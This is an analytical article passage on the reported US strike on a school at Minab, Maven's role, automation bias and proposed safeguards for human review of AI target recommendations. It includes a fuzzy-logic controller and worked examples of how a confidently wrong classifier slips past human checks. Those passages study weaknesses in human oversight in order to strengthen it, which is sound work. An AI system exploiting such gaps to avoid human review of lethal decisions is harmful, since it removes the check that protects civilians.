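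In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission said that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". This criticism applies however well Maven worked, because the attacking force, not its software, has the duty to verify targets.

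### Warnings about old records

Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, the inquiry officials told Bloomberg. They could not explain where this expectation came from. Their account suggests that staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound.

CNN's sources, by contrast, said that senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in both MIDB and MARS that some Iranian target records were out of date, according to Straight Arrow News. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes the CNN report as saying that the messages told commanders the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". A senior officer had to approve each target before it could go onto a strike list. Two of the three sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for the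 sake of speed and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

These accounts may describe different people. The warnings were in the databases, but the staff who relied on Maven may never have seen them. Commanders may also have dismissed the warnings before the site reached those staff. It is unclear from the published reports whether Maven displayed the warnings. If it did, staff went ahead despite an alert. If it did not, the record lost the sign of its age when it moved between systems, just as staff began to rely on it.

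The warnings may also have been too general to stop a hurried commander. Several targets had records more than a decade old, and most naval bases with old records are presumably still in use. A commander would have more reason to remove a site from the list if warned that it now has a playground than if warned only that its record is out of date and something might have changed.

Even so, a brief check of every target might have been feasible. With a current image ready for each of 1,000 targets and five minutes to look at it, the work would take

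(1,000 × 5)/60 ≈ 83 hours,

or a little over eight hours for ten analysts. A list of several thousand targets would take longer, and five minutes would not reveal every hidden civilian use. At Minab, though, an image from two months earlier showed children in the yard.

### Which failures came from automation

A useful way to separate the causes is to ask whether the same people, with the same records and orders, would have made each mistake without Maven.

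| Reported failure | Main cause | Likely without Maven? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the site's classification | Human record-keeping | Yes |
| The 2019 note stayed in an unlinked tool | Database design | Yes |
| Analysts left fixed sites until last | Priorities under time pressure | Probably |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Haste | Probably |
| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site | Staff cuts and planning decisions | Yes |
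| Staff prepared target lists in minutes | Automation, together with an order for a huge attack | Not at that speed |
| Staff expected Maven to flag bad data | Over-reliance on automation | No |

The unlinked databases would also have misled a team working with paper maps and telephones, because a reviewer who asked for the official record would have received the same wrong classification. Connecting the 2019 tool to MIDB might have exposed the mistake without any AI, if someone had read the note and acted on it. CNN's July report, carried by KEYT, also describes gaps in the target database as an apparent direct cause.

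Commanders who trusted the databases too much would have heeded the warnings, so bypassing them does not fit automation bias. It looks more like algorithm aversion, but CNN's sources gave haste as the motive and did not say that commanders doubted the warnings. A commander can believe a warning and still accept the risk. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a Palantir executive assuring the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision". If CNN's sources are right, the humans who approved the strike bypassed a correct warning from a machine.

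The clearest automation effect is the expectation that Maven would flag bad data. A person who skips a check because no alert has appeared commits an error of omission. How strongly the absence of an alert indicates good data depends on what the software checks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records are wrong and that a program flags 40 of these, with no false alarms. Of the 960 records without a flag, 10 are wrong, or about 1%. If the program does not check the records at all, all 1,000 are unflagged and 50 are wrong, or 5%. An unflagged record looks the same in both cases, so an officer who wrongly believes that the program checks records will underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

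The evidence for this error at Minab is incomplete. The inquiry officials said some personnel had the expectation, but no published account identifies anyone who left the school's record unchecked because of it. The staff may also have had grounds for the expectation, such as their training or something they had seen the software do before. In that case, whoever taught them what Maven could do would be partly at fault.

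It is harder to determine how much speed contributed to the strike. Maven let staff prepare a large list quickly, but the demand for more than 1,000 strikes in a day came from the administration. Without the software, planners might have attacked fewer sites, or they might have found more staff and repeated the same old entries by hand. The Minab site's record listed it as a high-priority naval target, so it could have been on a much shorter list too.

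Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, puts much of the responsibility on the military. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder also reports him saying that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. A shortage of skilled people would have made staff worse at catching old errors and more dependent on software to catch them.

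### Whether more automated checking would have caught the error

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the blame lay with the humans who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. He cites a Reuters report that the school appeared even in Iranian business listings.

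This account agrees with the later inquiry about where the mistake began, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation because it appeared months before officials described the reliance on Maven. People can introduce an error into a database and then miss it because they expect software to find it.

There is a strong case for a machine comparison of old and new images at Minab, because the fence, the entrance and the football pitch were all visible from above. In the usual procedure that Albergotti describes, human reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images in detail. Experts did not know whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer who sees only an old image has no anomaly to report and so no reason to request the comparison. If it were run on every fixed target,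 it would no longer depend on a reviewer noticing an anomaly.

Some targeting experts also want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any conflict. Such a check could have produced a specific warning, which commanders would have found harder to dismiss than a note about an old file. Frequent false alarms would make the check less useful, however. Armed forces also build walls and sports grounds on their own bases, so a program that marked every such change might flag hundreds of genuine military sites. Commanders in a hurry could then bypass these alerts as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones.

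Palantir rejects responsibility for the error. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of tools like Maven often work on assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir's reply covers what the company had promised, but does not explain why officers believed that the software would do more. The company employs several former senior military officials, some of whom work at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. No published account suggests that they encouraged this belief.

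After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some Centcom staff had thought Maven already did something close to this. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many wrong records they had missed or how many sound ones they had flagged. Without those figures, an officer cannot tell how much the absence of a flag should count in a target's favour.

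## Safeguards for an independent second judgement

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check what they are about to attack, but it does not specify how a person should check a machine's recommendation. Lawyers, engineers and officers have proposed several ways to keep the second judgement independent of the first. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from outside the military.

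### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but lawyers generally regard the duty as customary law, which binds non-parties too.

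*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden, such as delay, extra staff or a greater chance that the target escapes. Most rules of war do not allow this weighing. A commander can never justify a deliberate attack on civilians by citing the burden of sparing them, but can argue that one more check would have been too burdensome.

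Wolf also argues that the duty applies at every step where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian. With Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, staff had to decide which groups they could lawfully attack, whether to search for members with software or by hand, and which features would mark someone as a member. They then had to classify each person, and later confirm that the man entering a particular house was the one they had classified. Confirming his identity carefully cannot make up for having classified him by a badly chosen feature. If a slower method misclassifies fewer civilians, the law may require a state to use it.

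Lawyers disagree about how recommendation software affects this duty. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, defends Gospel and Lavender in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argues that modern armies collect more information than people can sort, and that overlooked intelligence causes many targeting errors. In his view, software can bring the relevant items together, replace stale data and give analysts more time to think. He suggests that failing to use such a system could itself breach the duty to verify in some circumstances. He regards a 20-second review as one step among many and thinks judging the process by that step alone is misleading.

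Schmitt acknowledges that he does not know first-hand how the IDF uses either system, and that reports of analysts accepting whatever the software produces are "especially troubling". He also relies on a description of Lavender as a database that does not itself identify anyone as a militant. If the officers who described ratings and thresholds are right, he is defending a different kind of system from the one they used.

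Dorsey and Bo want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons because bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight even when a person makes the final decision. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), written after the Minab strike, develops this argument. The duty to verify assumes that someone has a real opportunity to examine and challenge the information, and Woodcock and Dorsey argue that fast, large-scale systems reduce that opportunity. They also fear that lawyers will come to judge what is reasonable by the pace of rapid operations. An hour-long check might then seem infeasible only because armies are used to deciding in minutes.

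Both sides could be right, because the same software may find evidence that a target is civilian and also make a reviewer less likely to look for more.

### What US and international rules cover

Vetting is the closest thing in US doctrine to an independent second judgement, but it is optional. Rules for keeping records current are stricter but help only if staff follow them. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. By his account, many records went years without review, and the agency's leaders considered this acceptable.

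Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. On this reading, the directive would cover classification software built into a weapon system such as Patriot but not a list of proposed targets in Maven, although both can mislead a person in much the same way.

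Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who mention the recent use of such software in Iran, still describe this gap as open. They want the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and to require careful human review of every such target at each stage. They also call for legal reviews of the software and for logs that investigators can audit. But repeated review would add little if each reviewer saw the same label and image.

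The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before that framework is ready.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative that many other states have endorsed, is broader than the directive because it covers decision-support systems. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and states decide how much time and evidence a reviewer should have. The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons also addresses automation bias in its draft text, but its mandate concerns weapons, so a treaty based on its work might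 not cover software that only recommends targets.

Training alone may not be enough, since nobody has shown that education explains the West Point cadets' lower rate of over-reliance.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Some of the best evidence on combining human and machine judgement comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions, using cases from 324 real patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

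The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Having the clinical history reduced their average distance from the correct answer, but by only 4%, or just under one percentage point on a typical error of 22 points.

Agarwal and colleagues used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answers. The specialists had also read the clinical histories, which may explain part of the benefit of seeing those histories.

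Gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and did worse when the probability was in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that fitted this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had examined the same X-ray.

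The second mistake could easily occur in targeting. Suppose an analyst considers it equally likely that a truck is carrying launch tubes or irrigation pipes. A blurred image then shows shapes that are four times as likely with launch tubes as with pipes. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. A program examines the same image and labels the truck a launcher. If it has found nothing that the analyst missed, the probability should stay at 80%. An analyst who counts the label as a second, equally strong piece of evidence will multiply the odds again:

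4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%.

The analyst has become much more confident without learning anything new.

Training did not prevent these mistakes. Before they began, the radiologists learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to correctly answer questions about the instructions. Soldiers might need a different kind of training, such as practising on cases where the software is wrong and then seeing the true answers.

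### Recording a human judgement first

One proposal is to hide the machine's answer until a person has judged the evidence. An analyst would receive the picture of the truck without a box or label, record what it seems to show and how certain they are, and only then see the program's identification. If the two identifications differed, staff would gather more evidence or ask another analyst who had seen neither.

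The best support for these safeguards comes from a civilian experiment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people an AI's suggestions for making meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, and others had to wait or ask for it. Taken together, these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They still followed some, and participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

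People may still abandon a first answer after recording it, as most did in the simulated drone campaign when the robot disagreed. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients first without AI and then with its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues report no sign that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality, although they did not set out to test this as a safeguard.

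With this record, an army could compare analysts' first and final answers with what investigators later established, and count how often the software's output led analysts to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one. No such figures are public for Maven or Lavender.

Staff could also use a formula to combine the analyst's first answer with the machine's, instead of asking the analyst to revise it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible combination of a radiologist's unaided judgement and the AI's prediction would score 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They warn that people might change what they report if they knew a formula would use it. For example, an analyst who wanted a strike to go ahead could claim to be certain.

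Even when the label is hidden, an analyst who knows that the program chose the picture has a reason to suspect the truck. Mixing in pictures that the program did not mark would weaken this clue and reveal some of the targets and civilians the program missed. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a similar check, in which analysts examine samples of sensor data without any cues from the software.

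### Showing source, age and uncertainty

A target file could show the reviewer when each piece of evidence was collected, which sensor or person supplied it, and how often similar identifications had proved correct. If a truck had been labelled a launcher, the file might show "one drone image, 40 minutes old, no second source" beside the label. The reviewer could then see that three reports of a launcher all came from the same image, and count it only once.

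War on the Rocks (2026) goes further and proposes requiring systems to show competing explanations, alternative targets or uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. A commander who sees only the top-ranked target can approve or reject it but cannot know what the software discarded. In the truck's case, the display would have to include "pipes or building materials" as an explanation and show the evidence for it.

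Evidence from outside the military supports some of these ideas. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias from healthcare and other fields. They identified several measures that could reduce it, including showing up-to-date confidence levels, making advice less prominent, and giving information instead of a recommendation. The results of the sensor-to-shooter experiment are consistent with the last measure, at least for fairly reliable aids.

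But showing uncertainty did not protect the radiologists, who were shown the AI's predictions as probabilities and did worse when these were neither high nor low. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction. An army that insists on a human decision before every attack cannot leave cases to the AI alone, but it could more easily adopt the other option. When a program is unsure about the truck, staff could send an analyst the unlabelled picture without the program's score.

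The benefit of the clinical history suggests that new evidence helps a reviewer more than a better description of the old evidence. When judging a building on a target list, a reviewer would probably gain more from a recent photograph than from a precise confidence score for a ten-year-old one. Warnings about an image's age also need to be enforced. CNN's sources said that commanders at Minab bypassed such warnings, so a rule might have to block approval until someone has examined a newer image.

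### Questions and limits on cases

Woodcock and Dorsey use "friction" for the points in a process that slow people down enough to verify, doubt and make a legal assessment. They argue that designers should not treat this as inefficiency. One form of friction is a set of questions that a reviewer must answer before the approval button works:

- What evidence would you expect to see if this were civilian, and has anyone looked for it?
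- When did someone last observe the target directly?
- Which source does not depend on the others?

The reviewer needs to answer the questions without a draft from the software. If a language model drafts the answers, as one reportedly drafts legal justifications inside Maven, the reviewer is again checking a machine's work. People also learn to click through a question that never changes. Staff could vary the questions and sometimes include a case with a known error, then tell the reviewer whether they caught it. Palantir's new re-checking function for Maven could supply some of the challenges.

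Limiting the number of cases per reviewer protects the time needed to judge each one independently. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At five minutes per target, reviewing that many would require about 83 reviewers working without a break.

Under an equivalent limit, ten reviewers could check 120 targets in an hour, and the other 880 would have to wait or be dropped from the list. The limit works only if the army accepts this. If unreviewed targets go forward when the queue grows too long, the limit only determines how many targets receive a real check.

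Designers should not assume that AI will shorten each review. The radiologists took nearly three minutes per patient on average, and seeing the AI's predictions made them about 4% slower. The experiments with infrared images of ships suggest that more time does not help much without more evidence. Nobody appears to have published a test of caseload limits in real targeting, so any specific limit would be a judgement about workload.

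### A controller that decides when people check

Lowrance and colleagues, of the US Army War College, propose a controller that chooses how much human checking each target receives, rather than requiring a human check at every stage. They expect a war between major armies to produce thousands of targets a day, with many waiting in a queue for an analyst. They have not tested the controller, and they call for experiments.

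The controller assigns the target to one of three processes based on the AI's confidence in its identification and the commander's tolerance for risk, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A commander might set a low tolerance in a crowded city and a high one when enemy forces are about to overrun friendly troops.

- *Maximum involvement:* people lead the work and verify the software's output at every stage.
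- *Moderate involvement:* software does most of the work, but a person must inspect the identification or the estimate of unintended harm if it fails to meet a strict threshold.
- *Minimum involvement:* software does everything up to the final validation and authorisation.

A person makes that last decision in all three processes.

The method, called fuzzy logic, avoids sharp cut-offs by letting a number belong partly to two categories. In an example from Lowrance and colleagues, a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate". Four combinations of confidence and risk tolerance therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

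Each combination has a value for human involvement, from 0 (minimum) to 1 (maximum). Lowrance and colleagues describe the three on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other six are assumptions that follow the same logic.

| AI's confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

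The controller averages the four values that apply:

0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5.

A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and a result above 0.75 means maximum involvement, so this target receives moderate involvement.

Now suppose that the program examines the truck carrying pipes. It knows only three kinds of object (launchers, tanks and fuel tankers) and gives them raw scores of 4, 1 and 1. A standard formula called softmax turns these into confidence scores that add up to 1:

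launcher = e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e¹) = 54.6/60.0 ≈ 0.91.

The program labels the truck a launcher with 91% confidence because the truck looks much more like a launcher than like a tank or a fuel tanker, and the program has no category for a truck carrying pipes.

If the commander's tolerance is high, the controller's result is 0. The software identifies the truck as a launcher, selects a weapon and estimates the unintended harm without a human check. The officer who makes the final decision receives a completed file on a launcher and may have no reason to question it.

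The identification may also go unchecked under a cautious commander. For a low tolerance, this table gives 0.5, or moderate involvement, so a person inspects the identification only if the program's confidence falls below a threshold. If that threshold is 85%, the truck passes at 91%, and again nobody checks the label before the final decision. Designers could prevent this by requiring maximum involvement whenever the commander's tolerance is low.

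The controller is weakest when a program is confidently wrong. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, such as partly hidden targets in winter when the training pictures showed exposed targets in summer. The experimental Air Force program was right 25% of the time but rated its confidence at 90%. If 100 of its detections went through the process for minimum involvement, about 75 wrong ones would reach the final officer without an earlier check. An enemy could also exploit the controller with decoys that the program confidently identifies as targets.

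Random checks would help reveal this problem. If analysts with independent evidence examined 20 of that program's detections, regardless of confidence, they would expect to find about 15 errors rather than the two its own score implied. Commanders could then ignore the score or stop using the program in those conditions. Designers could add the age of the evidence as an input, since Lowrance and colleagues built the controller to accept more than two inputs.

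They also suggest that a later version of the controller could learn how much human involvement to require by tracking whether people corrected its past decisions. This would be risky if officers approved almost everything. The controller would count the lack of corrections as proof that its decisions were right and require even fewer checks, much as the Israeli officers reportedly made fewer checks after they came to trust Lavender.

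### Targets that escape and troops at risk

Every check takes time, and Lowrance and colleagues are right that delay can lead to deaths. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away, and troops under attack may die while an analyst looks for a second source. Article 57 allows for these risks, so it does not require the same check in every case.

The harm a second check can do depends on whether the target can move. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposed launchers are real, and that a ten-minute check catches 8 of the 10 mistakes but gives 18 real launchers time to escape. A commander would have to weigh the people saved by the check against those the 18 launchers might later kill. If the 100 proposed targets were buildings, the same check would catch 8 mistakes without letting any real target escape.

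For targets that leave only a minute to decide, the most useful precautions are those taken before the attack. Wolf points out that a state can reduce errors through its choice of methods and identifying features, which does not depend on the operator at the moment of attack. For example, narrower criteria for identifying hostile missiles might have saved the Tornado's crew in 2003 without lengthening the battery's decision. However, criteria that exclude more friendly aircraft may also miss an unusual missile.

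Commanders also create some of the time pressure themselves. They have little choice about when to strike a launcher that is preparing to fire, but a government planning a large opening attack can choose the date and the number of targets. That government would find it harder to argue that checking old records was not feasible if its own schedule was the only obstacle.
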